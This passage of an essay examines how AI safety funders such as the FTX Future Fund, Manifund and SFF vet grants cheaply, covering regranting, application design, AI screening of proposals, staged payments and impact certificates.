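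Elicit's commercial success is consistent with both readings, because customers pay for a useful tool whether or not it makes advanced AI easier to supervise. Better evidence would show whether users catch more errors when they can see the steps, and whether developers of the most advanced models learned anything from Ought's work. No public evaluation of the grant seems to answer either question. Beckstead and colleagues wrote in mid-2022 that few regrants had looked harmful, but the program had begun only months earlier, and it was too early to know what a project would contribute to safety or capabilities.

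### A cheaper source of money

If a safety label is enough to win a grant, it is especially valuable to people who could otherwise raise money only by giving something up. Suppose a startup needs $500,000 and an investor will provide it for 10% of the company. The founders think there is a 5% chance of selling the company for $50 million and otherwise expect it to be worth nothing, so by their estimate the 10% share is worth $250,000 on average. A $500,000 grant would let them keep that share, which gives them good reason to spend a few days writing about safety.

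An academic who wants to train stronger models also benefits if a safety fund pays for computing time that other funders have refused. Such applicants don't have to lie, since most useful AI research has some connection to safety. The fund may also get the weaker commercial projects, because founders with eager investors need a grant less.

Ren and colleagues list the pursuit of grants as one of three sources of safetywashing, alongside public relations and safety by association. They argue that it can lead to more research that claims to address safety but makes little difference to it. However, they measured benchmarks, and they give no example of an affected grant or estimate of how many there are.

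The direct evidence from AI safety grants is therefore thin. Linch's application is one anonymized case in which the reviewers remained unsure, and Elicit is a public case that reasonable people can judge either way. No funder seems to have published the share of its applications or grants that turned out to be mainly capabilities work. A fund could start measuring this by having two reviewers independently sort its past grants into safety and capabilities. If they often disagreed, applicants could easily describe capabilities work as safety.

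## Cheap checks before the money is paid

A funder with only an hour can't settle whether a project counts as safety or capabilities research, but the funder can still choose who may propose grants, what an application must contain, and who reads it first. These choices take little staff time and can keep out bad projects, though they also keep out some good ones.

### Regranting at the Future Fund

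The FTX Future Fund let other people choose most of its grants. It began with about 20 regrantors in late February 2022 and expanded to more than 100 in early April. Each had a budget of $100,000 to a few million dollars, and together they had more than $100 million to spend in six months. At least 50 other people had no budget but could recommend grants through a short form.

FTX Future Fund staff checked each regrant mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, usually within 72 hours. They also checked that it fit the fund's charitable mission and tax status, according to the fund's announcement of the program. Regrantors could fund people they knew if they disclosed any conflict. The fund left it to regrantors to notice a padded budget or unoriginal research.

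This system is harder for an opportunist to exploit, because they have to persuade someone who may know their former colleagues, not just fill in a form. It can also be fast. One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by a law student, Braden Leach, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, so Leach could accept it before he had to answer a law firm's job offer.

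By mid-June, regrantors had made 168 grants worth about $31 million. Beckstead and colleagues reported that regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. The average regrant was about half the size of the average open-call grant, so regranting took roughly a quarter as much staff time per grant. A reader asked whether the comparison counted the regrantors' hours, and no one from the fund answered.

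Staff thought they would have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants by dollar value, even without deferring much to the regrantor. That figure depends mostly on a few large grants. Eleven grants of $500,000 or more accounted for about $23 million, while 110 grants below $50,000 accounted for $2 million. Staff could have disliked all 110 and still reported more than 80%. We can therefore learn little from the 80% figure about small grants, which are the most likely to get light vetting.

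Staff also said they wouldn't have known about a majority of the regrants otherwise. The two answers suggest that regrantors were more useful for finding projects than for approving ones staff would have refused. If so, a fund could get much of the benefit by paying people to recommend projects and making the funding decisions itself.

These were early judgments by the people running the program. Most regrantors had held their budgets for about ten weeks, and many grantees had barely started work. Beckstead and colleagues said it was too early to know how much money the program had wasted, and they planned a more systematic review after the trial ended in the fall. That review could have been unusually informative, because the fund had partly randomized who got a budget and who could only recommend grants. The fund collapsed with FTX in November 2022, and no such review seems to have appeared.

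Regranting shuts out people no regrantor knows. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by mid-June, so even knowing one was often not enough to get a grant.

### Why the fund kept names private

The Future Fund didn't publish its list of regrantors. When a reader asked for the email addresses of those interested in a particular area, Jeff Kaufman guessed that regrantors would get too many requests if the list were public. Another commenter, Ryan Carey, thought a public list would make the system easy to game and let a single regrantor fund something harmful.

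Carey's worry is a version of the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a bad project has a 2% chance of fooling any one regrantor. An applicant who knows three regrantors has about a 6% chance of fooling at least one. An applicant who approaches all 100 regrantors on a public list has an 87% chance.

Privacy also makes it harder to tailor a proposal to a particular regrantor. One commenter imagined an applicant reading a regrantor's entire blog to write the perfect request. The commenter also worried that regrantors would suspect a motive behind every new friendship. They had heard from a former grantmaker who left the job partly because of the flattery. Linch wasn't sure this was worse than what already happens to people who can offer jobs or prestige.

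But privacy mainly prevents flattery from strangers. A regrantor's friends may know about the budget anyway, and they also know what the regrantor likes. The commenter who feared flattery acknowledged that secrecy could encourage nepotism, reduce accountability and reward people for socializing in the San Francisco Bay Area. The open call had given outsiders another way in, but the fund had no plans to repeat it soon. As a compromise, the commenter suggested that regrantors anonymously post what they were looking for, with a form attached, so that applicants could reach them without knowing whom to flatter.

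### Manifund's public regrants

Manifund took the opposite approach when it began regranting in 2023. *Announcing Manifund Regrants* promised to publish the names of the regrantor and the recipient, the amount, the project description and the regrantor's reasons. Anyone could list a project on the site for regrantors and other donors to consider. Manifund itself checked only that a grant was legitimate, legal and in line with its mission. The Manifund totals below come from its public dashboard, *Where regrantors give*.

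| | Future Fund, to mid-June 2022 | Manifund, 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | More than 100 | 22 |
| Grants | 168 | 331 |
| Total | $31M | $5.1M |
| Average grant | $185,000 | $15,000 |
| Regrantors' names | Private | Public |

Publicity lets outsiders object to how the money is allocated. Soon after the launch, an anonymous commenter noticed that Manifund had given $50,000 budgets to one of its founders and to the founder's wife, who was building the website, and asked whether this was corrupt. The founder answered that they needed to make grants themselves to build a good product, and that they had told their main donor in advance. Not everyone was satisfied, but no outsider could have raised the question if the list had been private. Regrantors also disclose conflicts of interest in their public comments. One who gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the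 forum LessWrong, mentioned that their employer was working with Lightcone on new projects.

Publishing grant details can harm applicants. One early grant was for medical expenses, and a commenter pointed out that such disclosures hurt people with unusual names more, because anyone can find them with a search. Manifund advises people with sensitive projects to apply to other funders.

Publishing names hasn't removed the dependence on networks. Manifund admitted that its first regrantors were mostly from the Bay Area. In 2026 it published *Who we'd like as regrantors*, a list of 34 people it hoped to recruit. Many were past regrantors, successful grantees or employees of AI companies. Only one was in the category for people with unusual networks, which Manifund said it wanted to expand. Even a stranger can post a public listing, but a regrantor still has to notice it.

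Manifund has reviewed some of its own grants. Richardson, in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, praised an early one to Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure develops inside AI models during training. The main regrantor had mentored the group's founder and so knew things about him that an application wouldn't show. Richardson also described three regrants that seemed a poor fit for the program:

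- $200,000 for a new AI benchmark whose details were confidential, and which Richardson feared might speed up capabilities research
- $250,000 from a regrantor to a project of his own organization
- $100,000 to a group that may have been growing too fast for its inexperienced leaders

Manifund stressed that these weren't necessarily bad grants, and the regrantor who funded his own organization disputed the choice of example. But all three passed the central check, since none was illegal or illegitimate. Manifund noticed that such grants tended to be large, to go to established organizations, and to come from a single, extremely busy regrantor. A fund could turn that pattern into a simple rule that a second person must review any regrant above $100,000 with only one backer. Small grants would still go out just as quickly.

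Manifund's strongest claim for its program is about its grants to Timaeus. Regrantors gave Timaeus about $143,000 in 2023, and it later merged into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* treats the early grants like shares in a startup and calculates that they would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on all regranting.

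Manifund wrote this to raise money, and it measures success by what a later funder paid rather than by any effect on AI safety. The later funding also isn't fully independent evidence. The founder of Timaeus said Manifund's public support helped persuade other funders, so a public regrant can attract money whether or not the project is good.

### Asking to see some work

A fund that keeps an open call can ask applicants to show work they have already done. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* proposed requiring "proof of novel work," meaning that anyone who wants money to solve a problem should first have contributed something new to it. A detailed write-up or a useful side project would count. The Future Fund's staff similarly preferred first drafts and prototypes to abstract descriptions.

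In Spence's terms, work done before applying is a good signal if serious applicants can produce it with less effort than others can. Someone who has thought about a problem for a year probably has notes or code to send, while an opportunist has to start from nothing. Leach had written his paper before anyone offered him money. The founders of Timaeus had published a long explanation of their research idea with a six-month plan.

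In the hypothetical fund with light review, people with weak projects apply because applying costs $1,000 and a 10% chance at $50,000 is worth $5,000. Suppose the fund also requires a prototype, which costs $500 for someone already working on the problem and $6,000 for someone who isn't. If everyone with a strong project has already started, they will still apply, but people with weak projects who haven't started won't.

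| Light review | Strong projects funded | Weak projects funded | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prototype | 80 | 200 | $14M |
| Prototype required | 80 | 0 | $4M |
| Prototype required, and 30 strong applicants can't afford to make one | 56 | 0 | $2.8M |
| Prototype required, but AI lets anyone make one for $1,000 | 80 | 200 | $14M |

The third row describes people with full-time jobs, children or no savings, who may have good ideas but can't work unpaid for a month. Without them, the fund supports fewer strong projects than the 60 it would get from careful review. It could avoid some of this loss by paying a few hundred dollars for a prototype, or by accepting a two-page analysis instead. Some projects, such as those that need expensive computing time or private meetings with officials, can't produce a prototype.

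The last row is becoming more realistic as AI gets better at writing code and papers. A prototype can still give reviewers something to test, but it is no longer much evidence of commitment. A short conversation about why the applicant made particular choices would be harder to fake.

Asking for proof of prior work does little to prevent relabeling. The computer scientist with the blurry photographs has five years of publications and could send them all. A funder would have to ask for work on the safety problem itself and judge whether it was new, which may require a specialist.

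### What the form asks

Changing an application question takes a funder almost no effort. After the open call, Beckstead and colleagues considered asking applicants to write more concretely about what they would do. It can be hard to tell from a vague proposal that the applicant has no plan. If the proposal says "interview 20 chip engineers by June", a reviewer can question the plan and a later funder can check whether it was carried out. Asking for this detail mostly burdens people doing exploratory work, who may not know what they will be doing in four months.

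The fund also wanted applicants to explain more concretely how their work would improve humanity's chances over thousands of years. Their answers might expose projects with no connection to the fund's aims, but Elizabeth was tempted to exaggerate the benefits of nutrition tests when faced with this sort of question. The request for concrete plans seems safer, since applicants can answer it without making claims about humanity's long-term future.

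Another planned question was about existing funding and pending applications to other funders. Applicants can answer it in minutes, and the reviewer learns which funders to ask about the project. Applicants can leave out a refusal, and those who disclose one are at a disadvantage if the funder treats every refusal as damning. The fund could reduce the temptation to hide refusals by also asking the reason for each one, and by saying that it doesn't count a refusal for lack of money against anyone.

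The Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* tells for-profit applicants to be ready to explain why they need a grant. This is an easy way to guard against startups that could raise money from investors but would rather not give up shares. It may also put off companies whose safety work would never earn a profit, though they should find the question easy to answer.

Some funders split the application in two, with a short first form for everyone and a longer one for those who pass. This can attract more weak projects, because people who are likely to fail save more time. Suppose the invented fund splits its application, which costs $1,000 to complete, into a $100 first form and a $900 second form. The first reader passes 90% of strong projects and 10% of weak ones.

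| | Strong project | Weak project |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the single form | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Average cost of two stages | $910 | $190 |

Under careful review, a weak project's 1% chance of approval was worth $500, which was too little to justify filling in the single form but is enough to justify applying in two stages. All 2,000 people with weak projects would now apply. If the overall approval rates stayed the same, the fund would spend $1 million on 20 of those projects, and reading the 2,100 short forms for five minutes each would take 175 hours. Under light review everyone applies anyway, so splitting the form attracts nobody new and saves applicants more than $1.6 million worth of time.

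If the Future Fund's staff had rejected every application that the first reader rated below 6, they would have avoided further work on the middle range of applications and lost about eight of the 69 grants. The estimate is rough because the first rating probably influenced the final decision. But it suggests that a hurried funder could stop debating borderline cases without losing much value, unless the eight grants included one of the rare enormous successes.

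### A call to one specialist

Asking a specialist one question can expose a problem, as when Linch asked a scientist about an academic's supposedly new research. Foresight sends strong submissions to technical advisers and may then ask written questions or hold a short call. This isn't light vetting, since Foresight aims to decide within eight weeks of a deadline, but a much faster process could still include a single call.

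A specialist's veto can still cost more than it saves. Under light review, the invented fund approves 80 strong projects and 200 weak ones. Suppose a call about each project costs $200, and the specialist rejects 60% of the weak projects and 10% of the strong ones. The fund spends $56,000 on calls and saves $6.4 million by avoiding 128 grants, but it loses eight strong projects. If each would have done $2 million worth of good, the loss is $16 million, and the fund would have done better without the calls.

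With these numbers, the calls become worthwhile if the average weak project does at least about $80,000 of damage. A fund could therefore call only about projects that might be dangerous. It could also ask the specialist for facts, such as whether anyone has already tried the idea, and make the decision itself. People who challenge the accepted view in a field have the most to fear from a veto, because the obvious specialist to call often holds that view.

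### AI as a first reader

AI can read every application for very little money. *Announcing Manival* (Nottingham, 2025) describes Manival, an evaluator that Manifund built in a few weeks in 2025. The funder lists criteria, such as the team's expertise or how the project is meant to help. One AI model searches the web and scores the project on each criterion, with reasons. Another combines the results into an overall evaluation and a score from 0 to 10. Nottingham expected Manival to be most useful for flagging promising projects, and didn't want people to defer to it.

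Manifund doesn't seem to have published a test of Manival's accuracy. One commenter tried it on an applicant they were familiar with and was surprised by the low score. Manival had deducted points for a lack of information about the team, although there was plenty. A funder who automatically rejected low scorers would have refused this applicant because of that mistake.

Better measurements come from public science funding. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models' scores with reviewers' scores for 2,267 proposals submitted to two UK research councils in 2023. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average. Given two proposals, it picked the reviewers' preferred one 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

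The model's scores correlated weakly with those of individual reviewers (0.19 on average), but the correlation between two reviewers was only 0.24 on average. Members of the final panels agreed more with each other (0.38) and less with the model (0.14). The model also saw only part of each application.

Thelwall and colleagues suggest using AI to find the weakest proposals for quick rejection. If scores follow a bell curve and the AI's scores have a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' scores, rejecting the AI's bottom fifth would remove about a third of the proposals in the reviewers' bottom fifth and about a tenth of those in their top fifth. A human check of the rejections could save some of the strong proposals. The Spanish foundation La Caixa already combines AI screening with a fast human check.

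Thelwall and colleagues also think it might be acceptable to let AI decide alone on emergency funding or on grants too small to justify an expert's time. Many AI safety grants are this small. But a funder hoping for a few big successes would need to know whether AI misses the unusual projects that light vetting is meant to let through, and we can't learn that from how often AI agrees with ordinary reviewers.

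An AI model may need only a short summary to assess a proposal. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, tested several models on 142 Swedish medical proposals from 1994. The highest correlation with expert scores was 0.33, from a model given only titles and summaries, and it fell to 0.24 when the same model was given the full text. The sample is small and old, but the result gives some support to screening on a short first form.

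In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) tested which flaws AI reviewers notice. They planted 42 kinds of flaws, one at a time, in six real engineering and computing proposals and checked whether the AI's review criticized each flaw. The table's percentages for each type of flaw combine three ways of setting up the AI reviewer and leave out partial detections.

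| Planted flaw | Example | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Poor fit with the call | A new requirement in the call that the proposal doesn't meet | 41% |
| Budget | Inflated costs, or no justification for them | 29% |
| Timeline | Too much work in too little time | 21% |
| Impact | Irrelevant partners | 14% |
| Competence | Missing key staff, or weaker evidence of skill | 8% |
| Clarity | Vague methods, unexplained abbreviations | 6% |

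The AI reviewers missed nearly four in five flaws overall. They caught budget problems more often than most other flaws, so they might help a little against padded budgets. But they almost never noticed weaker evidence of an applicant's competence, and Linch found that doubts about competence or fit were the usual reason the LTFF rejected projects it had seriously considered.

The scores were also noisy. When the AI read a whole proposal at once, only 14% of the variation in its scores reflected real differences between versions of the proposals. Reading section by section raised this share to 50%. Having five AI "personas" review the proposal and a chair combine their views used far more computing and did no better than a single reading.

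The two UK studies used small or medium-sized models that researchers could run on secure computers, because the proposals were confidential. The Swedish study also used models that anyone can download. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger and would probably catch more, but nobody seems to have published a comparable test of them on ordinary research grants.

AI can also check simple facts. Wagh and Hanna report in *The Future of Grant Making* that MIT Solve, which funds social entrepreneurs, tested a system based on GPT-4 and found it most reliable on basic, objective criteria. *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes how another funder, Stanford Impact Labs, reviewed applications as usual and then showed AI reports to its decision-makers before they finished the shortlist. The reports included points that the human reviewers had missed, and they affected some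 marginal decisions. Used this way, AI doesn't reject anyone on its own, but it gives decision-makers more to read.

Applicants can use the same tools. Nottingham suggests that they run their proposals through Manival to find out what needs clarifying. They could also revise a proposal until the score stopped rising, whether or not the project had improved. *Addressing a grant evaluation bottleneck in EA with an AI* describes a tool that helps people write proposals for effective altruist funders. More than 100 people tried it in its first five days. The tool is meant for capable applicants who don't know the movement's vocabulary. It could make funding fairer to them, but it would also help someone who was only pretending to be interested.

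Thelwall and colleagues warn that applicants may start writing for the AI instead of for experts, but none of these tests measured how much a score rises when they do. A funder could measure this by having people rewrite old, rejected proposals to raise their scores from its AI evaluator without changing the projects. Keeping the exact criteria private would make gaming harder, but honest applicants would also lose useful guidance.

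### Warnings against overreacting

Worry about opportunists can lead funders to adopt checks that do more harm than good. In *The vultures are circling*, CitizenTen warned funders against funding only safer projects, testing applicants' loyalty to effective altruism, and giving less money to young people.

CitizenTen argued that the reasons for making risky grants hadn't changed, so stricter funding would turn effective altruists into another cautious institution. But the same post claimed that easy money was attracting worse applicants, which can change whether light vetting is worthwhile. In the invented fund, an extra strong project cost $50,000 with the old applicants and $550,000 with the new ones. CitizenTen's warning makes more sense as an argument against avoiding risk than as one against checking applicants, because a funder can demand better evidence that an applicant is serious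 and still fund an idea that will probably fail.

The objection to loyalty tests is stronger. CitizenTen expected them to drive away people who disagree with the consensus and make the community worse. Passing one would also be a bad signal in Spence's sense, because an opportunist can easily recite the approved beliefs, while an honest skeptic has to lie or lose the grant. Asking for a prototype avoids this problem, since skeptics and believers can make one equally well.

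Starting with a small grant would limit a funder's losses on young applicants without excluding anyone for their age. Requiring a long track record would exclude almost every student, and Coefficient Giving's early grant to a student project led to MATS. CitizenTen pointed out that Alexander Hamilton ran a business at 16, but one famous example, chosen with hindsight, doesn't show that large grants to teenagers are wise.

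In *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, Stein-Perlman advises funders to be "somewhat muggable," because a funder who can never be fooled will also turn down some excellent projects. But Stein-Perlman adds, "Prefer to be mugged by the world than by a potentially-adversarial agent." When a $50,000 experiment fails because the idea was wrong, the funder loses only that $50,000, but when a funder pays $50,000 to someone who manipulated it, others may learn to do the same. If each such payment leads, on average, to 0.8 more of the same size, the first eventually costs the funder $250,000 in total.

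Stein-Perlman therefore suggests giving up a little value to be harder to exploit. But refusing to consider any urgent request would have been a mistake in Leach's case, where the deadline came from a law firm and the regrantor had approached him. A funder can usually find out where a deadline came from by asking the applicant when they learned of it and why they didn't apply sooner.

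## Incentives that act after the money is paid

A funder that can't tell in advance who is manipulating it can make manipulation less profitable by holding back part of the money. Suppose an opportunist has a 10% chance of getting a $100,000 grant, and applying takes time worth $2,000 to them. If the fund pays the whole grant at once, applying is worth $10,000 on average, so they apply. If it pays $10,000 first and the rest only for results the opportunist can't produce, applying is worth $1,000 on average, so they stay away without the fund having to spend more time on applications.

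### How small the first payment has to be

A first payment deters opportunists only if its value, multiplied by the chance of approval, is less than the value of the time and effort they spend applying. Light vetting makes deterrence harder because approval is more likely and the form is shorter.

| Chance of approval | Cost of applying | The first payment must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,000 | $20,000 |
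| 30% | $2,000 | about $6,700 |
| 10% | $100 | $1,000 |
| 30% | $100 | about $330 |

A fund with a 15-minute form therefore can't deter many opportunists this way, though it loses only $10,000 rather than $100,000 to each one it approves.

The fund also has to recognize bad results. In the original example, the opportunist will apply if they have more than an 11% chance of passing off worthless work as good enough for the other $90,000. AI has made convincing reports easier to produce. Checking results takes staff time, but the fund only has to check grantees. In the invented fund under light review, a two-hour check on each of the 280 grantees would take 560 hours, compared with 4,200 hours for all 2,100 applicants.

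People who sincerely overrate their projects will still apply, because they expect to earn the second payment.

### Slow results, quick results and no savings

Research on how to control future AI systems may take years to prove useful, so a payment due after six months can depend only on early signs of progress, which gives grantees a reason to produce those signs. Suppose a researcher can choose between a project that is sure to produce a minor paper in six months and one with a 10% chance of a major advance. If the remaining $90,000 depends on having a result, the researcher would receive all of it for the minor paper but only $9,000 on average for the ambitious project. The payment rule would therefore discourage ambitious projects, even if the fund had adopted light vetting to find them.

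The fund could instead pay for a competent attempt, including one that fails. But judging whether an attempt was competent takes more expertise than checking whether a paper exists.

Staged payment also shifts risk to the grantee. A researcher who needs $5,000 a month to live on, and gets $10,000 now and the rest after six months, has to find $20,000 to cover the gap. An opportunist who never intends to do the work doesn't have this problem. Monthly payments that stop if the grantee does no work would be easier on people without savings, though two payments of $10,000 would be enough to attract the opportunist in the example.

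The Foresight Institute uses a mild version. It may pay longer or larger grants in tranches, with later ones depending on progress, and it asks grantees for brief updates on spending and agreed milestones. This protects the grants where Foresight has the most to lose, but small grants, which usually get the lightest review, would still go out in one payment.

### Refusing to renew

A funder can get some of the same effect without withholding any of the current grant, by refusing the next one. The LTFF refused some of the applicants in Linch's examples because their earlier grants had produced poor results or none.

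The threat of losing a renewal works only on people who want another grant. A grantee might spend four months of a six-month, $20,000 grant on freelance jobs that earn $15,000. If this lowers the chance of a second $20,000 grant from 70% to 20%, it costs the grantee $10,000 on average, so freelancing is still profitable. If the next grant would be $60,000, the expected loss is $30,000 and the grantee does better by working on the project. The prospect of renewal can therefore keep people honest if they hope for a career in AI safety, but it does little to deter someone who plans to take only one grant.

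The funder also needs to remember how past grants turned out. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has no reporting requirements of its own and generally doesn't track what grantees do after a grant, though the organization that pays the money may ask for reports. One of SFF's temporary evaluators complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* that nobody is responsible for following an applicant from year to year. New evaluators give a second chance both to applicants whom the previous group misjudged and to applicants who wasted their last grant.

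### Speculation grants

SFF can pay quickly and review more fully afterward. About 40 people, called speculators, each have a budget, typically $400,000, and can approve urgent grants on their own, sometimes within a week. Applicants must still complete SFF's full application, which evaluators assess in the next round. SFF pays the difference if the evaluators recommend more than the speculation grant, and the grantee keeps the whole grant if they recommend less.

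For the grantee, a speculation grant followed by a larger recommendation resembles staged payment. In the 2025 round, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio had a speculation grant of $20,000, and evaluators then recommended a total of $754,000. But the larger sum depends more on a closer look at the plan than on results, because only a few months pass between the two decisions.

The speculator has something at stake too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* (2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical speculator, Alice, who starts with a $200,000 budget and recommends a $50,000 grant.

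1. SFF pays the grant and reduces Alice's budget to $150,000.
2. In the next round, evaluators judge how much good the grant does, compared with the most valuable dollar in the round. They decide that the $50,000 was worth as much as $33,000 spent at that top rate.
3. Jaan Tallinn, who funds the program, chooses how much to put back into speculators' budgets. Here he chooses three times the total value of their grants.
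4. SFF adds three times $33,000, or $99,000, to Alice's budget, which is now $249,000.

If the evaluators had valued the grant at $10,000, Alice would have got back $30,000 and ended with $180,000. She never receives this money herself, so if she chooses badly, she loses influence and perhaps some reputation.

Alice can increase her budget by predicting what the evaluators will like, which may differ from what will turn out well. Five of the nine evaluators SFF named in 2025 were also on its public list of speculators. SFF removes a speculator's own ratings when it values their grants, but it can't remove the effect of tastes they share with the other evaluators.

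Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* partially measures how often the quick decisions looked too generous. Speculators had already paid out $6.15 million of the money that was later recommended, and their grants exceeded the recommendations by $590,000. Seven grantees account for the whole excess. The largest gap was $150,000, for an organization that had received $235,000.

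The true excess is probably larger, because those seven all received some recommendation. The round had about 120 proposals, but the published list of recommendations has 88 entries. Most of the missing proposals probably had speculation grants too, and if evaluators recommended nothing for them, the entire grant was excess.

### What the 95% figure means

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) reports that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. The share is so high because an application needs a speculation grant to be sure of an evaluation, and evaluators can add applications without one but rarely do. In *What I Learned About EA Funding by Trying to Get Some*, Terri Clark, an applicant, mistakenly describes the figure as the share of speculation grant requests that SFF approves.

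Suppose 1,000 organizations apply, speculators fund 200 of them, and evaluators add five more. Then 98% of the evaluated applications have a speculation grant, although speculators approved only 20% of requests. SFF gives no approval rate, but it notifies applicants whom speculators turn down.

Eligibility rules also keep out some opportunists. SFF recommends grants to charities in most countries and to companies in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia, with occasional exceptions elsewhere. Individuals need a fiscal sponsor, a charity that agrees to receive and manage the money for them. An unknown applicant with a plausible proposal therefore has to convince a charity as well as a speculator, or set up a company with a bank account.

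The evaluator who criticized SFF also thought its long application kept promising projects away. SFF's side replied that a shorter form would bring in more low-effort submissions, which would compete with better ones for attention. Speculators approved over $8 million in April and May 2026, so the form hasn't stopped the program from growing.

### Rewarding people who choose well

The FTX Future Fund paid its regrantors for choosing grants. According to Beckstead and colleagues, the pay depended on the volume and quality of their grantmaking, and partly on whether the fund itself later backed projects they had seeded. The fund also increased the budgets of some very active regrantors who had made good grants.

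Suppose a regrantor earned $1,000 for each grant and another $5,000 if the fund later supported the project. A project that staff were 60% likely to support would earn the regrantor $4,000 on average, and a strange one with a 5% chance would earn $1,250. The bonus therefore encourages regrantors to choose projects that the staff will consider good. But Beckstead and colleagues also valued regranting because it covered their own blind spots, and a bonus that depends on the staff's approval discourages regrantors from funding good projects the staff would overlook. Paying for each grant is also risky because regrantors would earn $1,000 even for funding a hopeless project.

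Lightspeed Grants let some evaluators pay urgent applicants before its round ended. Habryka said it would then raise or cut each evaluator's budget according to how much value their grants seemed to have produced. Changing evaluators' budgets instead of their pay avoids rewarding them personally for making many grants.

A commenter on *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) suggested repaying early donors. If a small funder gives a project $50,000 and Coefficient Giving later gives it $500,000, $50,000 of the larger grant would go back to the small funder. Small funders now have a reason to avoid projects that Coefficient Giving would support anyway. Repayment would give them a reason to find those projects early, and they would lose their own money on projects that nobody else wanted to fund. But like the Future Fund's bonus, repayment would push small funders toward projects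 the large funder prefers.

### Paying for results with impact certificates

Retroactive funding goes further, with the funder paying only after a project has succeeded. Most people can't work for a year on the hope of being paid, so supporters proposed impact certificates. *Impact Markets*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, compares them to venture capital. A founder pays for a planned project by selling shares in it to investors. If the project does well, a philanthropic funder buys the investors' shares.

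Investors have to vet proposals instead of the funder, because they lose money on bad ones. But the funder's payments for successes must also cover the investors' losses on failures. If investors put $50,000 into each of ten projects and only one succeeds, they profit only if the funder pays more than $500,000 for that one.

Alexander and Manifold tried this in 2023 with 18 projects, mostly about forecasting rather than AI safety. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results* reports that investors put in $33,220. Six months later, five judges valued the projects, and the organizers paid about $31,000, some of it to founders who had kept shares. Only three projects made their investors a profit. The best was a class on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. The teacher expected ten students and got 60, and the judges valued the project at $7,500. An investor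 had bought all of it for $300, so the teacher got none of the gain.

Investors bore the cost of their mistakes, but they were poor at predicting what the judges would want. They spent the most, $8,000, on subsidizing prediction markets that the judges saw little need for. Nobody invested in a news site that the judges would have valued at $6,000, because its founder had priced it at $20,000.

Six months was also too short. One project in India was unfinished, so the judges had to guess how it would turn out, which retroactive payment was supposed to make unnecessary. One judge recommended $50,000, but the median recommendation was $1,000. Judges of AI safety research would often face the same problem. Alexander rated the trial four out of ten.

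In 2024, AI safety projects could take part in a second market. According to *Retro funder profile and Manifund team recs ACX Grants 2024*, four philanthropic funders, including SFF and the LTFF, were interested in buying results. To comply with securities law, investors could use their winnings only for further donations, according to Astral Codex Ten. The four funders don't seem to have published what they paid.

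Another platform, AI Safety Impact Markets, became the AI Safety GiveWiki. It combined donation records with later evaluations of projects to recommend where to give. *Regrant up to $600,000 to AI safety projects with GiveWiki* advertised $614,401, which was the total budget of about 50 interested donors. The post estimated that a user might move less than 10% of it, or about $61,000, to a better project, and neither figure is a payment for results.

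Manifund began as a way to run impact markets and still thinks they could coordinate philanthropy at scale. But *What happened to impact markets?* reports that Manifund's plan to prove this through small tests "didn't pan out," because small markets weren't worth the complication and few people are good at choosing early projects. Funders vet lightly because of that same shortage of people who choose well, so certificates don't remove the problem. Manifund has never arranged a really large retroactive payment, so it hasn't tested whether more money would attract better investors.

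### Profits without losses

A certificate can't be worth less than nothing. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022) points out that investors gain if a risky project turns out well but lose no more if it causes a disaster than if it does nothing. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of earning $1 million from a retroactive funder and a 60% chance of doing serious harm. Its certificates are worth $100,000 on average, even if everyone agrees the project shouldn't go ahead.

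Speculation grants may have a similar weakness. A commenter on *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source* noted that if SFF never values a grant below zero, speculators who want larger budgets should gamble. For example, there might be 20 speculation grants of $50,000 each and $1 million to put back into budgets. If one grant has a 10% chance of looking a hundred times as valuable as each of the others, its speculator has a 10% chance of getting about $840,000 of the $1 million. That averages $84,000 for a grant that cost $50,000 and may do harm the other 90% of the time. In practice, evaluators look at the grant within months and can mark it down for recklessness before anyone knows how it turned out.

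Retroactive funders could likewise refuse to pay more than a project seemed worth at the start. But after a success, people tend to think the risk was smaller than it was. Careful funders also can't lower the price much, since investors need only one careless buyer.

Commenters suggested making investors post collateral, which they would lose if the project did harm. If the project above costs $50,000, investors expect a profit of $50,000, and the collateral would have to exceed about $83,000 to remove that expected profit. Few individuals could risk that much, and the requirement would deter some good projects too. Someone would also have to decide which projects had done harm, and people in AI safety can disagree about that for years.

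The team behind the Impact Markets platform replied that it had spent most of June 2021 to March 2022 thinking about such risks. It compared giving up on the idea to abandoning self-driving cars because someone might tamper with street signs. However, it was still looking for a reliable fix.

### Looking back at old grants

Public reports can also deter people who care about their reputation, since anyone can see who received money and ask what came of it. The LTFF published reports on its grants. SFF lists its recommendations with the amounts and marks those that an evaluator wished to disown publicly. Both mostly describe what a grant was for, so finding out what it achieved takes a later evaluation.

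In *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (2025), Richardson looked back at three Manifund regrants that he thought had gone well. One gave $37,000 to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology that grew from 26,000 to 51,000 subscribers after the first payment. Another paid for a 2024 survey of AI safety research. Richardson still endorsed that grant, but reported that the survey got about half as many votes on LessWrong as the previous year's, that a planned version for policymakers never appeared, and that one of the regrantors was less enthusiastic than he was.

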